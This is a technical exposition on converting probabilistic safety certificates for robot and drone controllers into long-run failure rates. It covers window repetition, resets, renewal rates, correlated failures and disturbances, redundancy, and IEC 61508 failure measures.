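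Unlike a certificate, a mesh gives an estimate that may be too optimistic. *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gillen and Byl, 2020) compares a mesh estimate with simulation for a one-legged hopping robot. The eigenvalue estimate was 110.2 steps before a fall, but 2,500 simulated runs averaged 85. Sampling error in the simulations is only about 1.6 steps, so it doesn't explain the difference. The standard deviation of the simulated lifetimes was 80 steps, close to the mean, as expected with a constant hazard rate. Gillen and Byl note that the eigenvalue estimate becomes more accurate for more stable robots, but checking it by simulation takes too much computation for those robots.

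### When the hazard keeps changing

A loop with several long-lived modes may take a long time to reach a constant failure rate. Suppose a robot has two gaits, with failure probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ per step, and switches between them about once in a million steps. If half of all runs start in each gait, the hazard is initially about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per step. By step 5,000, almost all the runs that started in the riskier gait have failed, so the hazard among the survivors has fallen to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, even though no individual robot has become safer.

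The memory constant in this example is only about 0.01 because the riskier runs end quickly, and Saglam and Byl's definition counts a start as forgotten if the run has failed. Despite this small value, an engineer who measured the rate only on robots that had already run for 5,000 steps would miss nearly half of all failures among new robots. In the extreme case, a condition such as a manufacturing defect is set randomly once for the whole run, and the modes never mix.

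The hazard can also vary in a cycle. When Byl and Tedrake had their motor-driven walker repeat the same 7-metre track, they found several eigenvalues of nearly equal magnitude just below 1. The distribution of surviving walkers then changes with their position on the track, and the hazard can rise at each difficult section. The failure rate per step therefore depends on where the walker is, though a rate per lap is still meaningful.

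Wear changes the transition probabilities. Suppose the three-state robot's chance of recovering from the degraded state falls from 0.50 to 0.10 over several years, and its chance of staying degraded rises by the same amount. The leading eigenvalue of the new matrix gives a failure rate of 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ per step, more than four times the original. Because the robot's starting state has little effect on its hazard after about ten steps, the hazard at any age is close to the rate calculated from the transition probabilities at that age. The same applies to slow changes in the surroundings, such as ground that becomes rougher over a season. A rate calculated for the new robot on smooth ground is valid only while the transition probabilities stay the same.

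## When can a guarantee for one window be repeated over a longer run?

Suppose a vehicle burns exactly one unit of fuel per step and stops dangerously once it has used 150 units. The state is the fuel used so far, which starts at 0. The vehicle is safe for the first 100 steps with probability 1, so a certificate for those steps could have a failure bound of zero. Multiplying that bound by any number of repetitions still gives zero, even though every run fails at step 150.

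A window is a stretch of operation covered by one application of the certificate. Without refuelling, the second window begins with 100 units used, but the 100-step guarantee holds only for starting values up to 49. If someone refuels the vehicle after every 100 steps, the state returns to 0 and the vehicle never fails. Refuelling is an example of a reset, which returns the state to the start set so that the certificate applies again.

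### The repetition rule

Say that a window succeeds if the state stays safe throughout and is in the start set at the end. Suppose that from every state in the start set, a window succeeds with probability at least 1 − p. If the first window begins in the start set, then

P(failure within m windows) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ ≤ mp.

The proof goes one window at a time. Take the runs in which the first j windows succeeded. Each of them is now at some state in the start set. By the Markov property, what happens next depends only on that state and on new disturbances, so the next window succeeds with probability at least 1 − p, whichever state it is. Averaging over these runs gives

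P(first j + 1 windows succeed) ≥ (1 − p) × P(first j windows succeed).

Applying this m times gives a success probability of at least (1 − p)ᵐ, which is never less than 1 − mp. With p = 0.01, the bound on the failure probability is 0.096 for ten windows and 0.634 for a hundred, while the simpler bound mp gives 0.1 and 1.

The windows don't have to be independent. The first window may leave the drone in a worse part of the start set and so make the second window riskier, but the second window's failure probability is still at most p.

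The bound must hold from every state in the start set, not just on average. Suppose windows that begin in one half of the start set never fail and windows that begin in the other half fail with probability 0.02, so the average over the whole set is 0.01. If every window ends in the riskier half, each later window fails with probability 0.02, twice the average.

The state must also contain everything that affects the future, including any internal memory in a neural controller. A reset has to return that memory to the start set along with the position and speed. Mazouz and colleagues allow the controller to depend on the step number. For such a controller, the step number is also part of the state, and the count has to restart at the beginning of each window.

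### Why a safety certificate doesn't supply the reset

A safety certificate limits the probability of leaving the safe set, which is usually much larger than the start set. A run can therefore stay in the safe set but end outside the start set, where the certificate no longer applies, as the vehicle did with 100 units used.

A certificate with a continuous barrier would guarantee nothing if the start set were as large as the safe set, even though every safe run would then end in the start set. The barrier has to reach 1 at the edge of the safe set, so its values just inside the edge are close to 1, and the starting value γ would be 1.

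The bound on the barrier's average doesn't show that the system is likely to be in the start set after T steps either. The average of B is then at most γ + cT. If the start set consists of all states where B is at most γ, the probability of being outside it is at most (γ + cT)/γ, which is never below 1. Chen and colleagues note more generally that c-martingales give no lower bound on a reach-avoid probability, so they can't directly verify that a system reaches its target.

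An engineer could instead bound the probability of ending outside the start set. If this probability is at most q and the safety certificate's failure bound is p, the repetition rule holds with p + q in place of p. For example, suppose the drone in the corridor has the steep barrier exp(30(x² − 1)) and a start set of all positions within half a metre of the centre line. Over 100 steps, its probability of touching a wall is at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its probability of being outside the start set at step 100 is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Almost all of the combined bound therefore comes from cases where the drone is in no particular danger and would return to the start set a step or two later.

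### Resetting on arrival

With a reach-avoid certificate, a window can end when the state reaches the target instead of at a fixed step. If the target lies inside the start set, every successful window ends in the start set, and the repetition rule applies with p equal to one minus the certified reach-avoid probability. The arrival time is random, but the Markov property still holds at that time for a discrete-time process.

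The three benchmarks in Žikelić and colleagues' 2022 paper differ in whether reaching the target puts the system back in the start set. For the inverted pendulum, both state variables start between −0.3 and 0.3 and must reach the range from −0.2 to 0.2, so the target lies inside the start set. In the collision-avoidance task, the agent starts near the left or right edge of a square and must reach the middle. Something else would have to return it to an edge before the certificate could apply again.

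Even the pendulum's certificate is of little use when repeated, because the definition counts a run that begins in the target as having arrived at step 0. Once the pendulum reaches its target, the next window succeeds immediately, as does the one after that, so a thousand successful windows might cover no time. The certificate doesn't limit what the pendulum does between these arrivals.

To cover a longer run, each window has to include at least one step. This works for the drone with the same target as before, every position within 0.25 metres of the centre line. Start anywhere in the target and let the drone take one step. By the earlier argument, the probability of touching a wall before returning is at most the steep barrier's expected value after that first step. The worst starting points are the edges of the target, where this value is

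1.581 e⁻³⁰ exp(18.75 × 0.25²) ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻¹³.

Each return takes at least one step, so a million steps contain at most a million returns, and the failure probability over that time is at most 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. The linear bound γ + cT gave 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ for a drone that starts on the centre line. Repeating the one-window guarantee gives a looser bound here because it treats every return as if it began at the edge of the target.

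Many practical tasks have a more natural cycle. For example, a warehouse robot arrives with one load, receives another and sets off again. The certificate then has to cover the journey, and the handover has to leave the robot in the start set for the next journey.

### How to count timeouts

With a finite horizon, a window can also end with the robot safe but not yet at its target. The simplest valid choice is to count every such timeout as a failure, as the usual definition of reach-avoid probability does. The repetition rule then bounds the probability that at least one window ends in danger or a timeout, and the same bound holds for danger alone.

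It is a mistake to ignore timeouts if the robot keeps running after them. Suppose 0.1% of windows end in a crash and 0.9% in a timeout. Counting only the crashes gives a failure probability of 0.001 per window. But a robot that times out may be stuck beside an obstacle. If half of the robots that time out crash soon afterwards, the true probability is 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.009 = 0.0055.

A safe stop can justify separate treatment. If the robot shuts down after a timeout, and the shutdown itself goes wrong with probability s, then the probability of danger per window is at most

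P(danger before the deadline) + s × P(timeout).

The first probability needs its own safety bound, the shutdown needs separate evidence, and someone has to return the robot to the start set before the next window.

Certificates without a time limit, such as the reach-avoid supermartingale, have no timeouts. Their windows can be of any length.

### Chains of different controllers

The same argument works when each window has its own controller. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) use the example of a labyrinth in which some rooms contain lava in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*. A separate neural policy crosses each room, and each policy has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. The policies can be run in sequence if each exit set lies inside every entry set that it overlaps. Under this rule, a single policy can be repeated if its exit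 set lies inside its own entry set, which is the condition for repeating one window.

If each policy succeeds with at least a stated probability from all of its entry states, a simple model with one transition per room gives a valid lower bound on the probability of completing the whole journey. Running out of time counts as failure. For example, a 0.99 probability of success for each policy is enough to get through five rooms with probability 0.95. The method derives a requirement for each room from the overall requirement, and revises the room requirements when training shows that a policy can't meet its own.

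However, Neary and colleagues estimate each policy's success probability from simulated runs. The theorem needs the worst case over all entry states, which those runs may miss. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) instead proves a reach-avoid bound for each policy and multiplies the bounds along the route.

They tested this on nine rooms in a three-by-three square, where an agent has to travel between opposite corners without touching a wall. Their earlier method could not certify any probability for a single policy that made the whole journey. When they divided the journey into stages, the best verified route had three stages, with certified probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these gives a lower bound of about 33% for the whole journey. The simulated paths in the paper never touch a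 wall, so the bound may be far below the true probability.

Small improvements in each stage matter more as the chain gets longer. The 2023 paper therefore also tightens the bound for a single stage. Suppose the certificate V is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 at unsafe states, which by itself gives a failure bound of 0.01. If no step can move the agent far, V needs many steps to climb from 1 to 100, and its average shrinks during all of them. With values that the paper considers typical of the nine rooms, the climb takes about 200 steps and the average shrinks by 1% at each. The failure bound is then

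0.01 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0013.

For ten such stages in a row, the total falls from 0.096 to about 0.013. The improvement requires a maximum step size, so it doesn't apply to a drone with normally distributed gusts.

The route through the nine rooms can't contain loops. An endless patrol would also need a verified stage from the last room back to the first, and its guaranteed probability would shrink by the same factor on every lap.

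Xue, Wang and Ong (2026), in *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, bound the probability that a system visits a target at least k times before it leaves the safe set, without chaining single-window guarantees. One of their motivating examples is a drone that must spend ten minutes in total above a wildfire. Their certificate multiplies the barrier by a fixed factor at each visit, so it needs no separate counter and its conditions don't become more complex as k grows. Every step in the target counts as a visit, so ten consecutive steps count as ten visits. The bound therefore applies to time spent in the target, not to the number of completed round trips. Both of the paper's numerical examples have only one state variable.

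### The cycle-length error

Resetting on arrival changes how a failure probability becomes a rate. Suppose a robot's certificate has a horizon of 100 steps and a failure bound of 0.01 per cycle, where a cycle runs from one start to the next. It seems natural to divide 0.01 by 100 and get a rate of 10⁻⁴ per step. But if the robot reaches its target after 30 steps on average and immediately starts again, it completes more than three cycles in 100 steps and takes the risk each time. The correct rate is

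0.01/30 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per step.

In general, if each cycle fails with probability p and lasts L steps on average, n cycles contain np failures on average and take about nL steps, so the long-run failure rate is p/L per step. This is the basic argument of renewal theory, which studies processes that repeatedly start over. The horizon T is only a deadline, so L can't exceed T, and p/T is never higher than the true rate. The two are equal if the robot waits at its target until step 100 before starting again and stays safe during that wait, which the certificate doesn't cover.

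The time to the first failure gives the same answer. *Simple repair policies and decompositions for semi-coherent systems with simultaneous failures* (2026) considers systems that start afresh after every complete repair. The number of successful cycles before the first failure then has a geometric distribution with mean (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.01, that is an average of 99 successful cycles, followed by one that fails. If successful and failing cycles both last 30 steps on average, the mean time to failure is L/p = 3,000 steps. *Estimates of the probability of a regenerative process reaching a high level* (2025) also separates cycles with and without a failure, because their average lengths may differ.

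When p is only an upper bound, the rate calculation also needs a lower bound on L. A reach-avoid supermartingale gives an upper bound of 1/ε steps on the average time to arrival. Dividing p by this bound could give a rate that is far too low, because the agent may arrive much sooner. A maximum speed gives a valid lower bound. In the nine rooms, neighbouring target regions are at least 0.8 apart and the agent moves at most 0.1 per step, so a successful stage takes at least eight steps. Failed cycles may be shorter, but they have little effect on the average when p is small.

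### What happens after a failure

A long-run failure frequency only makes sense if operation continues after each failure. Someone has to return the system to the start set, and the repaired system has to behave like the original. If a crash bends a rotor and the drone keeps flying with it, the certificate no longer applies, because it was derived for the undamaged drone. If a crash destroys the drone, the frequency applies to a series of identical replacements, and the meaningful figure for a single drone is its mean time to failure.

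The long-run frequency of failures can depend heavily on the state after restoration. *On the Hill relation and the mean reaction time for metastable processes* (2020) studies a relation from biochemistry that gives this frequency exactly when the process returns to a fixed starting distribution after each failure. The frequency is then one divided by the mean time to failure from that distribution.

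The earlier robot with two gaits fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per step in one gait and 10⁻³ in the other, and switches gaits about once in a million steps. If every repair puts it back in the safer gait, its failure rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per step. If every repair puts it in the riskier gait, the rate is about 9 × 10⁻⁴, more than 80 times higher. A certificate whose start set includes both gaits must hold for starts in the riskier one.

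Repair time also affects the result. Suppose each repair of the robot with 30-step cycles takes as long as 10,000 steps. Repairs then add an average of 100 steps to each cycle, and the failure frequency falls from 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ per step of calendar time, even though the robot is no safer while it is working. Slower repairs would lower the figure further, so anyone reporting a rate should state whether it counts repair time.

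### What a reset costs

For a c-martingale, the failure bound for a window of T steps is γ + cT. With a reset every T steps, dividing by the length of the window gives a rate of at most

(γ + cT)/T = c + γ/T per step.

Each step of operation adds the slack c to the bound on the failure probability, and each reset adds the starting value γ. The full γ is needed each time because a reset may put the system anywhere in the start set, including at the state with the highest barrier value.

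This also gives a tighter bound on the failure rate when cycles end early. The same stopping argument shows that a window of random length has a failure probability of at most γ plus c times its average length. If a cycle lasts L steps on average, the rate is therefore at most c + γ/L. The p/L calculation uses the full 100-step bound for every cycle, even one that lasts only 30 steps.

The following table applies this to the three earlier certificates, which all guarantee 0.99 over 100 steps. The last three columns give the bound on failures per step.

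| γ | c | Reset every 30 steps | Every 100 steps | Every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.005 | 0.00005 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Only the certificate with γ = 0 has the same rate for every reset interval, so dividing 0.01 by the horizon gives a valid rate for it even with 30-step cycles. An engineer who knows only the overall bound of 0.01 has to assume the worst case, which is the top row for cycles shorter than the horizon.

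The resets and the steps between them contribute equally to the bound when T = γ/c. For the drone with the steep barrier and a start set that extends half a metre to either side, that is about 3,100 steps. With a reset every 100 steps, the failure rate is at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹² per step, and 97% of that bound comes from the resets. A smaller start set would reduce each reset's contribution, but each reset would then have to place the drone more accurately.

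Resets don't improve the linear bound if the same barrier conditions hold throughout the run. The bound over m windows with resets is mγ + cmT, while the bound for a single window of mT steps is γ + cmT, which is never higher. Resets are necessary when the certificate or the controller is valid only for a fixed number of steps, when the task moves the system to a new starting state, or after a failure.

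If the only resets are repairs after failures, there is one reset per failure. The long-run failure rate r then satisfies r ≤ c + γr, which gives

r ≤ c/(1 − γ).

For the earlier certificate with γ = 0.001 and c = 0.0001, the bound on the probability of at least one failure reaches 1 after 9,990 steps. But if every repair returns the system to the start set, the bound on the frequency of failures stays at about 1.001 × 10⁻⁴ per step however long the system operates.

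## What does independence between windows change?

Neither the expected number of failures nor the simplest bound on their probability requires the windows to be independent. Let pᵢ be the probability that window i fails, and count 1 for a failed window and 0 for any other. The average count for window i is pᵢ, and averages add up whether or not the windows affect each other:

expected number of failed windows = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

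The probability of at least one failure can't exceed this sum, which is the union bound. Both statements require only a figure that is valid for each window separately.

The tighter formula in the repetition rule, 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, requires the bound p to hold for each window whatever happened in earlier ones. Suppose exactly one window in each block of a hundred fails, at a random position. Each window then fails with probability 0.01, and each block is certain to contain a failure, but the formula gives 0.634. This is too low because the last window in a block is certain to fail if the first 99 succeed.

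### Two worlds with the same average

Suppose each window lasts ten seconds, so an hour has 360 windows, and the average probability of failure per window is 0.01. After a failure, someone resets the system and it continues running.

If each of the 360 windows in an hour fails independently with probability 0.01, the hour contains at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 0.97. If instead conditions make every window fail on one day in a hundred and none fail on other days, a randomly chosen hour contains a failure with probability 0.01. The expected number of failed windows is 3.6 per hour in both cases.

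Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that also covers the cases in between. It has two parameters: the overall failure probability x, and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

With x = 0.01 and n = 360, this gives:

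| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Average length of a burst of failures | Probability of at least one failure in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1 window | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2 windows | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 10 windows | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 100 windows | 0.045 |
| 1 | endless | 0.01 |

Whether independent or clustered failures are safer depends on the consequences of a failure. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a 1997 report for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood use the example of a spacecraft. If each failed cycle of its software loses one photograph, the total number of failures matters. If the first failure ends the mission, only the time to the first burst matters. If the craft can survive a short burst, both the frequency and the length of bursts matter. In *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*,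 Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues note that controlled systems can usually tolerate short bursts of errors.

Strigini and Littlewood write that control software can fail in bursts because of corrupted internal memory, an overloaded computer, or sensor readings that drift slowly through a region the software handles badly. They conclude that if the failure probability per run is correct, assuming independence underestimates the probability of survival. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, conclude the opposite, that assuming independence is optimistic.

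The two results are compatible because they hold different quantities fixed. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi fix the chance that a window fails after a successful one. If that chance stays at 0.01 while the chance of failing after a failure rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the share of failed windows rises from 1% to about 9%, and an hour contains about 33 failed windows on average instead of 3.6.

If a certificate covers the prevailing conditions and every window begins in the start set, its failure bound of 0.01 applies to each window, whether the previous one succeeded or ended in a failure and a reset. Bursts of failures therefore can't raise the average above 0.01. However, resetting the machine doesn't change the weather, so the next window may begin in conditions the certificate doesn't cover.

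### Does the certificate cover the bad day?

Write θ for conditions such as wind, friction or wear, and p(θ) for the failure probability of a window under those conditions. A certificate of 0.99 could mean either of two things:

- p(θ) ≤ 0.01 for every θ in a stated range
- the average of p(θ) over all conditions is at most 0.01

The bad-day world satisfies only the weaker, average statement, since p(θ) is 1 on the bad day.

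The stronger statement is easy to prove for the drone in the corridor when the crosswind is steady. If the wind shifts the average gust by up to 0.1 metres in either direction and the standard deviation stays at 0.1, the largest expected rise in B = x² per step is 0.0233 instead of 0.01. The failure bound over ten steps rises from 0.1 to 0.233, but it holds on every day with wind in that range. It also holds if the wind changes from step to step within that range, because the proof requires only that the expected rise, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 0.0233. A proof that uses a different barrier for each wind speed would cover only winds that stay constant throughout the window.

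Suppose instead that the gusts have a standard deviation of 0.1 on most days and 0.3 on one day in a hundred. On a gusty day, the drone hits a wall within 100 steps with probability about 0.3. On other days it almost never does, so the average probability over all days is about 0.003. A certificate of 0.997 could be correct as an average over days, yet about 30% of the windows on a gusty day would fail.

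A model that draws one of the two kinds of gust afresh at every step is even worse, giving a failure probability of about 0.001, a third of the true average. In that model, the drone is usually near the centre line when a strong gust hits, whereas on a real gusty day earlier gusts have already pushed it away.

Aviation engineers distinguish average risk from specific risk, which MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk* describes as the distribution of risk between different flights over an airplane's life. FAA guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits how far an applicant can average risk over conditions. For a discrete condition that the airplane is designed to meet, such as landing in very low visibility, the analysis should usually assume that the condition occurs with probability 1, so the rarity of fog does not reduce a landing system's calculated risk.

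For some other conditions, the FAA accepts a lower probability without further justification. One is a head wind above 25 knots during takeoff and landing, which it estimates occurs on about 1 flight in 100, or 1 in 200 according to a more recent study. A controller that always failed in such a wind would be a real example of the bad-day world. The FAA also warns applicants to check that the condition and the system failure are independent, or to account for the dependence.

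### Mixtures and falling hazards

If each kind of day has its own constant failure rate, the hazard over all days together still falls with time. Suppose a fraction πᵢ of days have rate λᵢ. The survival function is

S(t) = π₁ exp(−λ₁t) + π₂ exp(−λ₂t) + …

and the hazard at time t is the average rate among the systems that have survived until then. The riskier systems fail first, as with the robot that has two gaits. Differentiating the hazard shows that it falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates among the survivors. It stays constant only if all the survivors have the same rate.

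For example, suppose the failure rate is 1 per hour on one day in a hundred and 0.001 per hour on the rest. The hazard is 0.011 per hour at the start of the day, 0.0047 after one hour and 0.0011 after five. In an eight-hour day, the system fails at least once on about 1.8% of days, and more than half of those are high-rate days.

This falling hazard describes only the first failure of the day. If a crew repairs the system quickly and sends it back out in the same weather, the expected frequency of failures stays at 0.011 per hour all day, with about eight failures on a bad day.

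Hazards can also fall as successful cycles accumulate, without any mixture of days. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied two experimental versions of a nuclear reactor shutdown program with known faults. When each cycle's inputs were random and unrelated to the previous cycle's, the times between failures fitted a constant rate. Real sensor readings change gradually, so Bishop also tested inputs that drifted in small random steps. The probability that a run of successes lasted exactly n cycles was then roughly proportional to n⁻ᵏ, with k between 1.2 and 1.8. For k = 1.5, the hazard per cycle is about 0.5/n, or 5% after ten successful cycles and 0.5% after a hundred.

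Bishop explained this by the fact that each fault occupied connected regions of the input space, so the inputs are still close to such a region just after a failure and move away over time. When the average step was 10% of the input range, the hazard levelled off after about 100 cycles, roughly the time needed to cross the whole range. Bishop also argued that faster-changing inputs shorten the stretches of success and failure in the same proportion. Bursts of failures then become more frequent while the share of failed cycles stays the same, so the failure probability per cycle can't determine how often bursts begin.

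### What a good afternoon's testing proves

The bad-day world is hard to detect by testing. A team that tests for an hour on an ordinary day sees 360 successes. If windows were independent and failed with probability 0.01, this result would have a probability of only 0.027, so the team might conclude that the true failure probability is lower. In the bad-day world, the same result has a probability of 0.99. To rule out one bad day in a hundred with 95% confidence, the team would need about 300 randomly chosen days without a failure, though a few seconds of testing on each day would be enough.

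Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence can make such assessments extremely optimistic. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they give a self-driving car in suddenly changed road conditions and an aircraft in turbulence as examples of systems whose outcomes may be correlated. They also calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify after a long series of successful tests. If the assessor suspects at all that outcomes are positively correlated, this confidence eventually falls as successes accumulate, because an unreliable system with strongly correlated outcomes would also often produce a very long run of successes. This doesn't happen if the assessor has some prior confidence that the software contains no faults.

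A formal certificate doesn't rely on such tests, but its noise model is usually based on measurements. A wind record from one afternoon contains thousands of gusts, but they all come from one day's weather, so the record doesn't show how wind varies from day to day.

### Gusts that depend on the last gust

The certificate itself normally assumes independence at a finer scale, between the disturbances at successive steps, which makes the state a Markov process (Cosner et al., 2023). Real gusts often violate this assumption because they last longer than a controller's time step.

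Suppose each gust in the corridor keeps 90% of the previous one and adds a fresh random part:

w(k) = 0.9w(k−1) + e(k)

The e(k) are independent, with mean 0 and variance 0.0019. The gusts still have a long-run standard deviation of 0.1, so their long-run histogram would look the same as before.

Suppose a gust pushes a drone 0.2 metres to the right, leaving it 0.2 metres right of the centre line. If gusts were independent, B = x² would fall by 0.02 on average at the next step. Because the gusts are correlated, the next one averages 0.18 metres to the right, and B rises by 0.04 on average. That is four times the slack of 0.01, so the inequality behind the certificate is false.

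The standard deviation of the drone's position rises from 0.1155 to 0.1875 metres, which puts the walls 5.3 standard deviations away instead of 8.7. If the walls didn't stop the drone, it would be beyond one of them at step 100 with probability about 10⁻⁷, so the probability of hitting a wall within 100 steps is at least that high. The steep barrier's bound of 5.5 × 10⁻¹², computed for independent gusts, is therefore too low by a factor of more than 17,000.

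The repair is to make the latest gust part of the state. Call it g. The enlarged state (x, g) is again a Markov process, because the only new randomness at each step is e(k), which is independent. A barrier can now take account of the wind as well as the position. Take

B(x, g) = x² + 6g².

It is at least 1 at the walls, and its expected change per step is

−0.75x² + 0.9xg − 0.33g² + 0.0133.

The terms in x and g together are never positive, so the slack is 0.0133, only slightly more than the original 0.01.

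The start set must now limit the gust too. If the drone starts on the centre line with a latest gust of up to 0.1 metres, the starting value is 0.06 and the failure bound over ten steps is about 0.19. To apply the guarantee again, the operator must return the drone to the centre line and either wait until the latest gust is within the limit or prove a bound for stronger gusts. The same problem returns if the model leaves out some lasting influence on the gusts.

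Robust invariant sets don't have this problem. But in Wu and colleagues' all-time guarantee, the probability of reaching the invariant set is a product over K steps, (1 − ε)ᴷ, and still relies on independent disturbances.

### Multiplying failure probabilities

Multiplying failure probabilities to take credit for redundancy is valid only if the failures are independent. For example, a robot might have two control channels, each with a 0.01 probability of failing in a window, and be safe as long as either works. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail is 0.0001. If the same conditions cause both to fail, the probability is 0.01, and the second channel adds no protection. Without evidence about dependence, 0.01 is the smallest upper bound the engineer can justify.

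It isn't enough for the channels to be independent on any given day. Let each channel fail with probability 0.9 on one day in a hundred and 0.001 on the others, which again averages about 0.01. Even if the two failures are independent within each day, both channels fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0081,

which is 81 times the product of the averages. In general, for two channels with the same p(θ), the probability of a joint failure is the square of the average plus the variance of p(θ) between conditions. A certificate that guarantees p(θ) ≤ 0.01 under every condition removes this problem. If the failures are also independent under each condition, the joint probability is at most 0.0001 even on the worst day.

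That remaining independence needs its own evidence. The FAA asks for a common mode analysis, a search for shared causes that could make several supposedly independent parts fail. These include environmental factors and errors in specification, design, manufacturing and maintenance. The guidance also lists a sensor that feeds several systems and the loss of a power supply as possible common causes. Two copies of the same neural network that use the same camera would be hard to defend as independent in such an analysis, because an image that causes an error in one causes the same error in the other.

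If an applicant can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, and its rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Two channels with excellent certificates but no evidence of independence would therefore count as a single channel.

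## How do safety standards define failure per hour and per demand?

Engineers who build industrial plants, machinery and railway signals take many of their numerical targets from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. It covers safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there, for example by opening a valve when tank pressure gets too high. If a function rarely has to act, the target limits its probability of failure on demand (PFD). If it acts often or continuously, the target limits the frequency of its dangerous failures per hour (PFH). Aviation regulators use a third measure, the average probability per flight hour.

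### PFD: out of order when a demand comes

A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the standard's definitions, under which the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average unavailability. This is the probability, averaged over time, that the function is out of order when a demand arrives. Hidden faults are a major cause of unavailability. For example, a valve can rust shut without anyone noticing until they try to open it.

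Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, and a technician tests the function every τ hours and repairs any fault. The probability that the function is out of order is close to 0 just after a test and rises to about λτ just before the next one. The average is

PFD ≈ λτ/2.

With λ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and one test a year, the PFD is 0.018. Testing twice as often halves it.

### PFH: a frequency, despite its name

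PFH originally stood for "probability of a dangerous failure per hour". IEC 61508 now defines it as the average frequency of dangerous failures over a given period, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) also traces the abbreviation to the older name. A frequency counts every failure, including those after a repair, so Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Calculation of PFH*, treat PFH as the rate of occurrence of failures, the quantity NIST uses for repaired systems.

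When the safety function is the last layer of protection, a note in IEC 61508 allows the failure rate per hour to be approximated by F(T)/T, where F(T) is the probability of at least one failure within a period T. The approximation is accurate only when F(T) is small. Suppose the true rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the period is 20 years, a lifetime that may be claimed for some machinery components. Then F(T) is 0.93 and F(T)/T is 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about a third of the true rate, because the calculation ignores every failure after the first.

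### The four safety integrity levels

The standard groups its targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest:

| Level | PFD | PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The upper end of each band is the requirement. The lower end of SIL 4 limits what anyone may claim. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps these limits for a single safety system, on the grounds that they represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. The drone in the corridor has a calculated failure rate of 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ per hour, almost 6,000 times below the limit, and would get no credit for the difference. (The second edition,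 from 2010, is still the published one. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.)

IEC 61508 separates low demand from high demand at one demand a year. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand ask their students why the threshold should be there. One reason for this threshold is that the two columns of the table roughly agree there. A function with a PFD of 0.01 and one demand a year fails when needed 0.01 times a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is close to the top of the SIL 2 band in both columns. At ten demands a year, the same PFD would allow ten times as many accidents.

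### Demand rate times PFD

At low demand, the frequency of hazardous events is approximately

demand rate × PFD.

With a PFD of 0.018 and one demand every ten years, that is 0.0018 hazardous events per year.

The product assumes that the function is in its average condition at every demand, whatever happened at earlier demands. This assumption fails when several demands fall between two tests. The first demand after a fault causes the hazardous event and also reveals the fault. If a crew then repairs it, the function works again for later demands, so each hazardous event needs a new fault. The frequency of hazardous events therefore can't exceed λ, however often demands arrive, whereas the product grows without limit as the demand rate rises.

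If demands arrive at random at rate δ and repairs are immediate, the frequency of hazardous events is about

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−δτ))/(δτ)].

For the function with λ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 0.036 per year, and one test a year, this gives:

| Demands per year | Demand rate × PFD (per year) | Hazardous events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
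| 10 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.036 |

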